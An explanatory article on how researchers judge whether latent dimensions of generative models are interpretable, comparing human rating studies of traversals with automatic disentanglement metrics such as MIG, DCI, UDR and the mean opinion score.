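# Human studies of whether learned latent factors are interpretable, compared with automatic disentanglement metrics

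## Latent factors, traversals and what it means to interpret them

A generative model is a machine-learning system that trains on existing examples of data, such as faces, handwriting or speech, and produces new ones. Many generative models build each example from a short list of numbers, called latent dimensions. Researchers often say that a latent dimension "means" something, such as the size or rotation of an object. The property a dimension is supposed to stand for is a latent factor. Some studies test these claims by showing people how a picture changes as a dimension varies, then asking them to rate the dimension, name it or try to use it. Most work relies instead on disentanglement metrics, which are formulas that score a model without asking anyone, or on a figure that the researchers inspect themselves.

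### From a picture to a few numbers and back

A black 64-by-64-pixel image with one white shape on it contains 4,096 values, but a person could describe it with five: the shape's type, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. An encoder is a neural network that similarly reduces an image to a few numbers, and a decoder turns those numbers back into an image. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses "generative modeling" for the decoding direction and "embedding" for the encoding direction; some models do both. Training usually rewards the networks for good pictures without specifying what each number should represent, so someone has to work that out afterwards.

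*dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) is a standard collection of such images. It combines three shapes (square, ellipse, heart) with 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Every combination occurs exactly once, which gives 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. Colour is listed as a sixth property, but it is always white. Because its creators set these properties, dSprites has ground-truth factors, which are properties known to have generated the data. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, has no ground-truth factors. Each image comes with a label for the digit, but nobody recorded the slant of the writing or the thickness of the stroke.

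The models in this literature differ mainly in how much they press the numbers into order. An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder that learn together to reproduce their input, with no pressure on how the information spreads over the dimensions. A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds some. Its encoder gives a mean and a spread for each dimension instead of a single value, and training penalises these distributions when they stray from a fixed reference distribution, the prior, which is usually a standard bell curve in every dimension. The β-VAE multiplies the penalty by a number β, so that training maximises

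E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

Here x is the image, z the list of latent numbers, q(z|x) the distribution the encoder outputs and p(z) the prior. The first term rewards faithful reconstruction. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. With β = 1 this is an ordinary VAE. Larger values tend to give cleaner latent dimensions but less faithful reconstructions.

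Kim and Mnih (2018) explained this trade-off in *Disentangling by Factorising*. They showed that the penalty, averaged over the dataset, splits into the amount of information that z carries about x and the distance between the overall distribution of the codes and the prior. Only the second part helps keep the dimensions independent, but β multiplies both, so a large β also removes information that the decoder needs. To avoid this, their FactorVAE and the closely related β-TCVAE put the extra weight only on total correlation, a measure of how strongly the dimensions depend on one another.

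A basic generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a second network learns to tell those images from real ones. InfoGAN, a variant, also rewards the generator when some of its input numbers can be recovered from the image. Diffusion models start from noise and remove it over many steps. With GANs and diffusion models, researchers often move along a latent direction, a line through the space of latent numbers. This line need not follow any single dimension.

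### Making and reading a traversal

The usual way to find out what a latent dimension does is a latent traversal: a row of generated images in which one dimension changes and the rest stay put. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, describe a recipe that many later papers share. For the white shape on black it goes like this:

1. Choose a starting point. The encoder turns one image, the seed, into its latent numbers, for example (0.4, −1.1, 0.2, 0.9, −0.3). With a GAN, which has no encoder, one can draw the numbers at random.
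2. Choose a dimension, say the second, and leave the other four at their starting values.
3. Choose a range and a number of steps. Seven steps from −3 to 3 replace −1.1 by −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 in turn.
4. Run the decoder on each of the seven lists.
5. Lay the seven images side by side, then repeat with the other dimensions, one row for each.

The range of a traversal can determine what a viewer sees. The interval from −3 to 3 covers nearly all of a standard bell curve, and it suits a dimension whose values spread that way. *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (2025) reports dimensions with a much narrower spread, and replaces the fixed range with 1.5 times the smallest and largest values found in a batch of 128 images. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness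 Evaluation*, got better results from ranges centred on each example's encoded value, and warn that too few steps may hide a pattern. A badly chosen range can make a good dimension look broken, because the decoder then has to produce images from values that were rare in training. The seed also matters, because each row shows a dimension's effect on only one picture, and its effect on another may differ. Ross and colleagues therefore drew their traversals from five random starting points.

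In a clean traversal row, one property changes smoothly and everything else stays the same. Burgess and colleagues give a good example from a model they trained on a coloured version of dSprites. In one row, only the shape's vertical position changes. Other rows show changes in horizontal position, size, shape and rotation, and three more show changes in colour. The last two rows show no change because the model left those dimensions unused.

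*Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) shows two traversal rows on Shapes3D, a dataset of simple coloured objects in a room. Only the angle changes along one row, while several attributes change at once along the other. In *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (2020), every dimension of the β-VAEs shown alters both rotation and lighting. A model can also spread factors over more dimensions than necessary. When Burgess and colleagues trained an ordinary VAE on images of a blob that varied only in horizontal and vertical position, it used four dimensions for the two factors. The blob jumped at some points along the rows, and some images near the jumps contained two blobs. A β-VAE with β = 150 used only two dimensions, and the blob moved smoothly along their rows.

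Traversals are harder to interpret with photographs or realistic objects, because the viewer has no list of factors to check against. On a dataset of chairs, the same researchers saw smooth changes in viewing angle, size, and leg and back style, sometimes with more than one changing in the same row, but said it was unclear what the dimensions should correspond to.

### Matching a factor, being independent, being understood

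Latent dimensions can each match a ground-truth factor, be statistically independent of one another, or be understandable to a person, and they can have one of these properties without the others. A tidy figure of traversals makes it easy to confuse the three and conclude that all of them hold.

Most researchers call a representation disentangled when each latent dimension matches one ground-truth factor, and entangled when dimensions mix several. For Kim and Mnih, a change in one dimension should correspond to a change in one factor, but in *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA* (2026), a change in one factor should correspond to a change in one component of the representation. A model that uses two dimensions for horizontal position, and neither for anything else, meets the first definition but not the second. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition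 of Disentangled Representations*, found general agreement that a dimension should not mix factors, but open disagreement about whether a factor may occupy several dimensions.

Statistical independence means that the value of one dimension carries no information about the others. VAE variants press for it in the hope that matching will follow. It need not, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose z₁ sets the horizontal position of the shape and z₂ the vertical, and both follow independent standard bell curves. Now define

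u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The new numbers u and v also follow independent standard bell curves, and a suitably adjusted decoder produces the same collection of images from them. But raising u while v stays fixed moves the shape along a diagonal, so each new dimension mixes both positions. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this problem is general. For any distribution with two or more independent dimensions, infinitely many one-to-one transformations leave the distribution unchanged while making every new dimension depend on every old one. A method trained only on the images therefore cannot distinguish the matched version from the scrambled one, and can succeed only if the assumptions built into the model happen to suit the data. Kim and Mnih also point out that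 codes carrying no information about the images have zero total correlation, so they are trivially independent but leave nothing to interpret.

A dimension is interpretable when people understand it well enough to describe it, predict it or use it. Disentanglement research mostly assumes that a dimension is interpretable if it matches a ground-truth factor, because people are presumed to understand those factors. Rotation in dSprites is a difficult case for this assumption. Orientation runs from 0 to 2π, so a shape near the bottom of the range looks almost the same as one near the top. A dimension can match this factor perfectly even though viewers cannot tell from a picture whether its value is low or high. Ross and colleagues found that people's answers were close to random guessing on this kind of factor. The failure is arguably only partial, since anyone can see that the shape is turning.

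People can also understand a dimension that matches no recorded factor. In the same work, people who handled models trained on MNIST gave dimensions labels such as "thickness" and "rotate", although MNIST has no recorded factors. This can happen even when a dataset does list its factors. Higgins and colleagues note that a model may represent colour by a single hue or by amounts of red, green and blue, and that neither choice is wrong. If a dataset listed red, green and blue as factors, a dimension that ran through the hues would mix all three, but a person would still understand it immediately.

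### Why people, and why mostly figures

Metrics that compare dimensions with ground-truth factors need a dataset with known factors, which in practice means a synthetic one. Medical scans, photographs and recordings, where an interpretable dimension would be most useful, don't come with such factors. Lang and colleagues still describe a field divided between metrics for synthetic data and researchers who assign meanings by looking at reconstructed images. There is also reason to ask people about dSprites, even though it has ground-truth factors. When Ross and colleagues began their work, they knew of no study that had compared the metrics with human understanding.

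Yet few researchers ran such studies, largely for reasons that Kim and Mnih gave in 2018. They called human assessment of traversals "too time-consuming and subjective", and argued that a reliable comparison of algorithms would require inspecting many traversals, over several seed images, training runs and points during training. They accepted that a traversal can reveal when a model has failed, and that inspection was the only viable option at the time for data without ground-truth factors. They therefore presented their own results on chairs and faces as annotated rows of traversals.

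The complaint that human evaluation takes too much time is reasonable. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with ten latent dimensions each, so one traversal row per dimension would produce over 120,000 rows. Subjectivity is a weaker reason to rely on traversal figures alone, because a figure judged only by the people who made it is no less subjective than one judged by outside raters.

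Researchers have nonetheless continued to use figures. *Variational views for self-supervised learning in radio astronomy* (2026) calls traversals "a widely used alternative" to metrics, and *Adversarial Disentanglement by Backpropagation with Physics-Informed Variational Autoencoder* (2025) observes that researchers often judge disentanglement by subjective expectations from their own domain. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) describes assigning dimensions to meanings by hand as time-consuming and automates this, but its procedure needs a labelled dataset and so does not help with unlabelled data.

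Human testing is also rare in the wider field of explainable AI, which tries to make models understandable to people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database of publications and found that 128 of 18,254 explainable AI papers (0.7%) tested their explanations on people. The search relied on words in titles and abstracts, so it probably missed some studies, but even if the true number were ten times higher, the share would be 7%.

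A figure also shows only the traversals its makers chose to include. *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* openly presents "some of the more meaningful traversals we could find". Readers of such a figure cannot tell how many other traversals looked worse.

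## How automatic disentanglement metrics work

A disentanglement metric covers every latent dimension, while a traversal figure shows only the ones someone chose to print. Most metrics need a dataset with ground-truth factors. They pass thousands of images through the encoder and compare the latent values with the factor values behind each image. The result is usually a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. Metrics define a good match differently, so the same model can score badly on one and perfectly on another.

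### Scores that keep one factor fixed

The researchers who introduced the β-VAE in 2017 also proposed a score for it. The β-VAE score tests whether a simple classifier can work out which factor a group of images has in common. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, computed it as follows:

1. Pick a factor at random, such as size, and a value for it.
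2. Draw two batches of 64 images that all have this size but vary in everything else.
3. Encode the images, pair them across the batches, and take the absolute difference between the two images in each latent dimension.
4. Average the 64 differences, which leaves one number per dimension.
5. Collect 10,000 such examples, train a linear classifier to name the fixed factor from them, and test it on 5,000 more.

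The score is the classifier's accuracy. If one dimension tracks only size, its average difference is close to zero whenever size is the fixed factor, so the classifier can easily identify size as the fixed factor.

The classifier's task can be too easy. Kim and Mnih trained a β-VAE on dSprites that had dimensions for horizontal position, vertical position and size but ignored rotation, yet it scored 100% on all four factors. When rotation was the fixed factor, none of the three dimensions was near zero, so the classifier could identify rotation by elimination. Kim and Mnih also objected that a linear classifier can identify a factor even when that factor corresponds to a weighted mix of dimensions, and that the score may depend on how the classifier is trained.

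Their replacement, the FactorVAE score, uses the variance of each dimension. All images in a batch share one factor, k, and the batch casts a vote for the dimension

j* = argminⱼ Var(zⱼ | factor k fixed) / Var(zⱼ).

Each batch gives one vote, which pairs the factor held fixed with the dimension that varies least within the batch, relative to its variance over the whole dataset. After many batches, each dimension is assigned to the factor for which it received the most votes. The score is the share of new votes that fit this assignment. There is no classifier to tune, and a factor the model failed to capture can no longer be identified by elimination. In the dSprites example, the votes for rotation would scatter over three dimensions already assigned to other factors, so the model would score about 75%. Two dimensions can still be assigned to the same factor without lowering the score.

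### The mutual information gap

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, wanted a metric with no classifier at all. Their mutual information gap (MIG) starts from the entropy of a factor, H(v), which measures how uncertain its value is before anyone looks at the latent numbers. A factor with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit, one with four has 2 bits, and the 40 orientations in dSprites have about 5.3 bits. The mutual information I(z; v) is the number of bits by which knowing dimension z reduces that uncertainty. For K factors,

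MIG = (1/K) · Σₖ [I(best dimension; vₖ) − I(second-best dimension; vₖ)] / H(vₖ).

Dividing by the entropy puts all factors on the same scale. Without this step, rotation in dSprites would count for more than shape simply because it has more possible values.

The subtraction is there because a high value for the best dimension is weak evidence on its own. In the earlier example, the two diagonal dimensions, u and v, both carry some information about horizontal position, but in equal amounts, so the gap is zero. The gap also shrinks when a second dimension repeats information that the first already provides, a repetition Chen and colleagues considered unnecessary.

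The separated attribute predictability (SAP) score has the same structure but uses prediction scores instead of mutual information. For each factor, it scores how well each dimension alone predicts that factor and subtracts the second-highest score from the highest. It then averages these differences over the factors.

### DCI: three scores from one table

Eastwood and Williams proposed DCI in 2018. It trains one model per factor to predict that factor from all the latent dimensions together. The models are of a type, such as decision trees, that also provides an importance score for each dimension. These scores fill a table R, where Rᵢⱼ is the importance of dimension i for predicting factor j.

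The disentanglement score asks whether each dimension concerns only one factor. It turns a dimension's importances into shares that add up to 1, and computes the entropy of those shares:

Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ and Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ.

The logarithm's base is K, the number of factors. A dimension that matters for only one factor gets Dᵢ = 1, and one that matters equally for all factors gets Dᵢ = 0. The overall score is the average of the Dᵢ values, weighted by each dimension's share of the total importance. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) explains that, with this weighting, irrelevant dimensions hardly count.

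Completeness measures the reverse, whether each factor is captured by only one dimension. The calculation is the same, except that the shares are taken across the dimensions for a given factor and the base of the logarithm is the number of dimensions. Informativeness is 1 minus the prediction error. *DCI-ES* (2022), an extension of the framework, points out that this score depends on the prediction model, because a weak model may fail to extract information that is present.

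The terminology is inconsistent. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) lists modularity, compactness and explicitness as other names for the three properties. *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (2021) uses "disentanglement" both for the first property and for all three together.

There is also an objection to DCI's use of entropy. According to *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019), a dimension should score well if it reflects one factor well and all others equally poorly, but DCI can give such a representation only 0.6. Suppose there are ten factors and 70% of a dimension's importance goes to one of them. If the remaining 30% is spread evenly over the other nine, the dimension scores about 0.45. If the whole 30% goes to a single other factor, it scores about 0.73, even though it then has a serious second meaning instead of a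 little background noise.

### The same model under MIG and DCI

Suppose a dataset has two factors, position (2 bits of entropy) and size (1 bit). A model's three latent dimensions carry the following information about them.

| Latent dimension | Bits about position (of 2) | Bits about size (of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 |

For position, the gap between the best and second-best dimension is 1.6 − 0 = 1.6 bits, which is 0.8 after division by 2. For size, two dimensions tie at 0.5 bits, so the gap is 0. This gives

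MIG = (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4.

For DCI, assume the importances follow the same pattern, with dimension 1 having all the importance for position and dimensions 2 and 3 sharing the importance for size equally. Each dimension is then important for only one factor, so every Dᵢ is 1 and the disentanglement score is 1. Completeness is 1 for position. For size, the shares are 0, ½ and ½, so completeness is 1 − log₃ 2, or about 0.37. The completeness score, averaged over both factors, is about 0.68.

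MIG is low because two dimensions encode size. In DCI, this lowers the completeness score but not the disentanglement score. Neither result shows whether the dimensions are interpretable. A person might find all three clear, since one moves the object and the other two resize it.

The opposite case, where one dimension encodes more than one factor, is more worrying because a high MIG doesn't guarantee that each dimension has one meaning. If dimension 1 carries 1.6 bits about position and 0.8 bits about size, MIG doubles to 0.8 when the other dimensions carry no information about either factor. But the DCI disentanglement score falls from 1 to 0 if dimension 1 is equally important for both factors.

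### Scores that need no ground-truth factors

For data without ground-truth factors, some researchers have looked for other signs of a good representation. One idea is repeatability. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, assume that disentangled models resemble one another, while every entangled model mixes the factors in its own way. Their Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR) checks whether models trained from different random starts learn the same dimensions:

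1. Train many models with the same settings but different random starts.
2. Pair each model with several of the others.
3. For each pair, calculate how closely every dimension a of one model follows every dimension b of the other over the same images. Ignore the sign, since one model may encode size from small to large and the other from large to small. This gives a table R(a, b).
4. Score each pair, and give each model the median of its pair scores.

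The score for a pair is

[Σ_b M_b² / Σ_a R(a, b) + Σ_a M_a² / Σ_b R(a, b)] / (n_A + n_B),

where M is the largest entry in the column or row concerned, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of dimensions that each model actually uses. If both models use two dimensions and each has one perfect partner, the score is 1. If all four similarities are 0.5, so that no dimension has a clear partner, it is 0.25.

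Duan and colleagues measured the rank correlation between UDR and four metrics that use ground-truth factors. Rank correlation is 1 when two scores put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. UDR's average correlation with the four metrics was 0.54 when it paired only models with the same settings, and 0.60 when it paired models across settings. The four metrics had an average correlation of 0.67 with one another, so UDR agreed with the metrics it was meant to replace almost as much as they agreed with one another.

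UDR has limitations too. It doesn't penalise a model for leaving out factors, and such models often score higher than complete ones. It can't identify a single good model among bad ones, because no other model would resemble the good one. The study supports UDR's central assumption for the VAE variants it tested, but the assumption may not hold for other kinds of model. UDR would also give high scores if every model learned the same mixture of factors.

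For GANs, Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, tested whether different latent directions have distinguishable effects. They generated an image, moved its latent numbers along one of K directions, and generated a second image. A neural network called the reconstructor then predicted the direction and step size from the two images. Reconstructor classification accuracy (RCA) is the share of pairs for which it predicts the direction correctly.

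The same work contains a second score, Direction Variation Naturalness (DVN), which tests whether a direction corresponds to a difference that also exists among real images. Its calculation has four steps:

1. Generate images from both ends of a direction, and train a classifier to separate the two ends.
2. Use this classifier to divide real images into two groups.
3. Train a new classifier on the real images, with those groups as labels.
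4. Test the new classifier on the generated images. Its accuracy is the DVN.

If the direction controls something like stroke thickness, the division should carry over to real digits and back. The new classifier should do poorly if the direction is an odd mixture with no counterpart in real images.

Voynov and Babenko compared random directions, directions along single latent dimensions, and directions that their own method had learned.

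| Score | Directions | MNIST | Anime faces | CelebA faces | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCA | Random | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| RCA | Single dimensions | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| RCA | Learned | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| DVN | Random | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| DVN | Single dimensions | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| DVN | Learned | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The learned directions have the highest RCA on every dataset, partly because the method trains them together with the reconstructor to be easy to tell apart. Random directions reach 0.85 on anime faces, so a high RCA means little without a baseline. RCA also depends on the number of directions, and on MNIST it fell from 0.98 with 16 learned directions to 0.79 with 128. A high RCA doesn't rule out directions that mix several factors, since a direction that turns and recolours an object is easy to distinguish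 from one that shrinks and blurs it. Voynov and Babenko acknowledge that RCA does not measure interpretability directly. DVN separates the groups of directions less well, and on ImageNet the learned directions tie with the random ones.

A newer proposal is the latent space separation index of Lang and colleagues, which measures whether different latent dimensions affect different parts of the data. One way to calculate it begins with traversals. For each dimension, the procedure records how much every output feature changes, where a feature is a column of a table or a pixel of an image. This produces a row of numbers Aₖ for each dimension k, and the index is

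c₁ · c₂ · Σ ‖ |Aₖ| − |Aⱼ| ‖ / Σ (‖Aₖ‖ + ‖Aⱼ‖),

with sums over all pairs of dimensions. The bars ‖·‖ mean the sum of the absolute values in a row. The fraction is 1 if no two dimensions affect the same feature, and 0 if all dimensions have identical effects. The factor c₁ lowers the index when the dimensions leave many features unexplained, and c₂ lowers it when one or two dimensions do nearly all the work.

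Lang and colleagues validated the index against the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores, not against human answers, using six types of model on two synthetic tables. They reported that the scores rise and fall together, but their results only partly support this. On the smaller table, the β-VAE ranked last of the six models on a version of the index adapted to known factors, but third on the FactorVAE score. On the larger table, four of the six models had a perfect 1.00 on both older scores and a fifth had 0.99, so the comparison could show little except that the β-VAE ranked last on all the scores.

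The index may also suit tables better than images. Changing an object's position affects many of the same pixels as changing its size, so these two dimensions would overlap and lower the index even if each is clear. The best model reached 0.891 on the smaller table when the calculation used traversals, but only 0.184 on MNIST and 0.116 on CelebA.

### How far the metrics agree

In an extended version of their earlier study, Locatello and colleagues compared these metrics across more than 14,000 models and eight datasets. Most of the metrics that use ground-truth factors correlated strongly with one another on dSprites and two of its variants, but only mildly on the other datasets. The β-VAE score was especially close to the FactorVAE score, as was MIG to DCI disentanglement.

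The Modularity score uses mutual information to measure whether each dimension depends on at most one factor. It had little consistent relation to the other metrics. The interventional robustness score, which measures whether a dimension that tracks one factor stays stable when other factors change, correlated only weakly with the others. This weak correlation is surprising because, when factors are independent, keeping one fixed and changing one alone should in theory be equivalent tests. The researchers suspected that the difference came from how the score is computed.

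MIG and DCI disentanglement also agree surprisingly closely, given that they can contradict each other completely in a small example. Locatello and colleagues explained this by looking at the metrics' steps separately. MIG, SAP, DCI and modularity each build a table that relates dimensions to factors, then condense it into one number. When the researchers applied every formula to the same table, MIG, SAP and DCI completeness rose and fell together, and DCI disentanglement followed them less closely. They concluded that MIG and SAP really measure completeness. The agreement also comes partly from the models, many of which either gave each factor its own dimension or mixed several factors over several dimensions. In both cases, the formulas give similar results.

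The way the tables are filled also causes disagreement, and changing it alone could change the ranking of models. For one Shapes3D model, the most entangled pair was object colour and size when measured by decision-tree importances, but viewing angle and wall colour when measured by mutual information. The researchers recommend the DCI formula, ideally with both kinds of table.

These differences can reverse a comparison. Of two models trained on Shapes3D, the one with the higher MIG (0.66 versus 0.33) had the lower DCI disentanglement score (0.77 versus 0.94). Locatello and colleagues also tested how well a choice based on one metric carries over to another. They chose the best training settings by one metric, retrained from a new random start, and compared the result with a randomly selected model. On the same dataset, the retrained model scored at least as well in 81.9% of trials when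 they evaluated it with the same metric, but in only 62.1% when they used a different one.

The number of labelled images also affects how reliable the scores are. Repeating the calculation with 10,000 images gave stable scores, but scores from 100 images were much less reliable. This makes it harder to apply a metric to a small labelled sample of real data.

### Tests with known answers

Correlations between metrics don't show which metric is right. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Who Guards the Guardians?* by writing encoders by hand instead of training them. They knew exactly how each encoder represented the factors, so they could attribute any wrong score to the metric. They focused on DCI disentanglement and two other common metrics, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) and R². MCC matches each factor with one latent dimension and averages the correlations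 of the matched pairs. R² measures how well a regression predicts the factors from all dimensions together.

R² is the clearest example of how a metric can be high when factors are predictable but not disentangled. In the example of the diagonal dimensions, horizontal position equals (u + v)/√2, so a linear regression recovers it perfectly and R² is 1, even though both dimensions mix the two positions. Joshi and colleagues note that R² does not distinguish such a mixture from dimensions that each match one factor. R² is a reasonable measure of whether the information is present, but not of how the dimensions divide it up.

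MCC has a similar problem when the factors correlate, as they often do outside synthetic datasets. If large objects in a dataset also tend to be heavy, a dimension that mixes size and weight correlates strongly with both. Joshi and colleagues proved that the MCC of an entangled encoder approaches 1 as the correlation between factors becomes perfect, and in their experiments it reached 0.97. DCI disentanglement instead fell close to zero for moderately mixed encoders that had kept all the information, so their scores hardly differed from those of useless encoders.

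Other failures depended on the number of dimensions:

- MCC stayed at 1.0 when an encoder kept one factor out of ten and dropped the rest, because it scores only the pairs it can match.
- DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 for an encoder that mixed all the factors, as the number of dimensions grew from 1.5 to 10 per factor.
- MCC gave 0.83 to an encoder that produced random numbers, when there were half as many dimensions as samples. With many dimensions and few samples, some of them match a factor by luck.

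R² scored the random encoder low, but it needed at least about 500 samples when the encoder transformed the factors nonlinearly, and DCI needed even more. The researchers advise reporting a random encoder's score with every result and not trusting MCC when there are more than about 0.1 dimensions per sample. An analysis of a language model with 4,096 dimensions and a few hundred samples far exceeds that limit.

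Joshi and colleagues consider all three metrics reliable when the factors are independent and there is exactly one dimension per factor. With twice as many dimensions as factors, the metrics still separated clean encoders from mixed ones. Many dSprites experiments have about that ratio, with ten latent dimensions and five varying factors, so the critique does not invalidate every published score. The problems are worse with large pretrained models and real data. Joshi and colleagues did not test discrete factors, such as the three shapes in dSprites.

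Researchers still use the older metrics. *Latent Verse* (Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for analysing biomedical representations that measures disentanglement with DCI, MIG and SAP.

### No term for a person

The metrics are calculated from factor values, latent values, output features and the accuracy of trained classifiers. None of them includes a measure of how people understand a latent dimension, so a metric can work as intended and still miss a difference that matters to a person. Suppose an object can stand in four places, numbered from left to right, and a latent dimension runs through them in the order 3, 1, 4, 2. The dimension still identifies the place exactly, so its mutual information with position is the full 2 bits and MIG is the same as for the order 1, 2, 3, 4. A DCI score based on decision trees may also stay the same, because trees can learn the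 scrambled order. But someone who moved a slider along this dimension would see the object jump back and forth, and would have to memorise the order to control it.

People influence the scores that use ground-truth factors only when the creators of a dataset decide which factors to record. Duan and colleagues describe this choice as unprincipled for most datasets, since several lists of factors may be equally valid. In the earlier example, the model that represents colour by hue would score lower if the dataset recorded colour as red, green and blue.

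## Yes-or-no ratings of traversals by specialists

The most direct way to find out whether people understand a latent direction is to show them traversals of it and ask. Voynov and Babenko did this in 2020, when they also proposed two automatic scores for GANs. Their test is the simplest of the human studies, and other researchers later adapted it for diffusion models.

### The mean opinion score

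Voynov and Babenko recruited eleven assessors, all with a background in machine learning or computer vision. The procedure was as follows:

1. For each assessor, draw ten random lists of latent numbers as starting points.
2. For each direction h, generate a row of images from every starting point z by decoding z + s·h, with s running from −8 to 8. The ten rows form one chart.
3. Ask the assessor whether the direction has a consistent effect across the starting points, and whether it changes a single factor that is easy to interpret.
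4. Mark the direction 1 if both answers are yes, and 0 otherwise.
5. Average the marks over all assessors and directions.

With A assessors and K directions, and m(a, k) as the mark that assessor a gives direction k, the result is

MOS = (1/AK) · Σₐ Σₖ m(a, k).

The mean opinion score (MOS) is the share of yes-or-no marks that were "yes", not an average on a rating scale. The method learned 64 directions for MNIST and scored 0.47, the same score it would get if every assessor found about 30 of the directions interpretable and no assessor found the rest interpretable.

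The consistency question matters because a direction may work on only some images. One direction in BigGAN, a large GAN trained on ImageNet photographs, turned the background white and left the main object unchanged. On pictures of coral reefs, which had no obvious main object, it blanked the whole image. An assessor's answer could therefore depend on the ten starting points. Voynov and Babenko used the same starting points for every type of direction, so the comparison between types was fair. But they drew new starting points for each assessor, so two assessors could disagree because they had seen different pictures.

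### Random directions as a baseline

Voynov and Babenko had the assessors rate the same three types of direction that they compared with their automatic scores.

| Directions | MNIST | Anime faces | CelebA faces | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Single dimensions | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Random | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

On MNIST and anime faces, the learned directions were clearly better than the alternatives, although assessors rejected more than half of them. On ImageNet, they were much better than random directions but only slightly better than single dimensions, which require no search.

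The CelebA column is the most important one for interpreting other studies because it shows why a random baseline is needed. Learned directions scored 0.30 and random directions scored 0.29, so the assessors found the learned ones interpretable hardly more often. Without the baseline, the 0.30 would have suggested that the method had discovered about 60 interpretable directions among the 200 it learned. The learned directions may still have been more varied or more useful, and the reconstructor could tell them apart more easily.

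The CelebA result may be partly due to generous assessors. *Extracting Features from Ratings* (2011), which discusses how to evaluate the dimensions of recommendation models, warns that hindsight bias lets people find a fitting label for almost any dimension if they have enough time. But generosity can't be the only explanation, because the assessors rejected every random direction for anime faces.

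Random directions may also have effects that people really can recognise. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a similar result from Bolukbasi and colleagues, whose annotators looked for patterns in the sentences that most strongly activated a coordinate of a model. They found patterns for 80% of the coordinates and 82% of random directions, but for only 14% of sentence sets chosen at random. The low figure for random sentences suggests that the annotators weren't seeing patterns everywhere, and that the sentences grouped by random directions did have something in common.

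Baselines also differ between models. Random directions scored from 0.00 to 0.29 across the four GANs, so a researcher who tests a new model needs to measure its baseline too.

### Many directions with the same effect

For BigGAN, Voynov and Babenko also asked the assessors what kind of change they saw along the interpretable directions. The categories were geometry (zooming, shifting and rotation), colour (lighting and saturation) and texture (effects such as background blur or added grass).

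| Kind of change | Learned | Single dimensions | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| Colour | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| Texture | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0 |

Learned directions and single dimensions had nearly the same mean opinion score on this model. But more than four fifths of the single dimensions that assessors could interpret changed colour or texture, while the largest group of learned directions changed geometry.

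All the geometric changes along random directions were zooms. Of 100 random directions, about 19 would count as interpretable, and about 16 of those would do the same thing. The mean opinion score counts each as a separate success. Ten directions that all zoomed in on the object would get a perfect 1.0, even though they would give a user only one control.

Learned directions can also repeat one another. Voynov and Babenko often saw duplicates when they set their method to learn more directions, and *LatentCLR* (2021), which presents another method of finding directions in GANs, reports the same problem. The score of 0.69 for BigGAN corresponds to 83 of 120 learned directions, but these probably had fewer than 83 distinct meanings. Duplicates are hard for the reconstructor to tell apart, which is one reason Voynov and Babenko also reported its accuracy.

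### The version for diffusion models

*Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adapted both the search method and the human test. The h-space is the set of values in the narrowest layer of the network that removes noise. Changing these values tends to alter the content of a picture, while changing the noisy image directly can distort the picture.

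The researchers recruited 16 assessors with a background in computer vision and prepared eight examples of each direction. Each example had nine images, evenly spaced along the direction. An assessor marked a direction 1 only if it met three conditions:

- the nine images changed smoothly in every example
- the change was consistent across all eight examples
- the change was easy to interpret.

Smoothness is a useful addition because a direction may have a clear meaning at both ends but jump abruptly in between, which makes it hard to control. The new test was more lenient in another respect, since Voynov and Babenko required a single factor, whereas Zhang and colleagues required only that the change be easy to interpret. They mention that their method also found mixed directions, such as one that changed both the thickness and the width of a digit. An assessor might accept this direction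 in the diffusion study but would have had to reject it in the GAN study, so the two studies' scores are not quite comparable.

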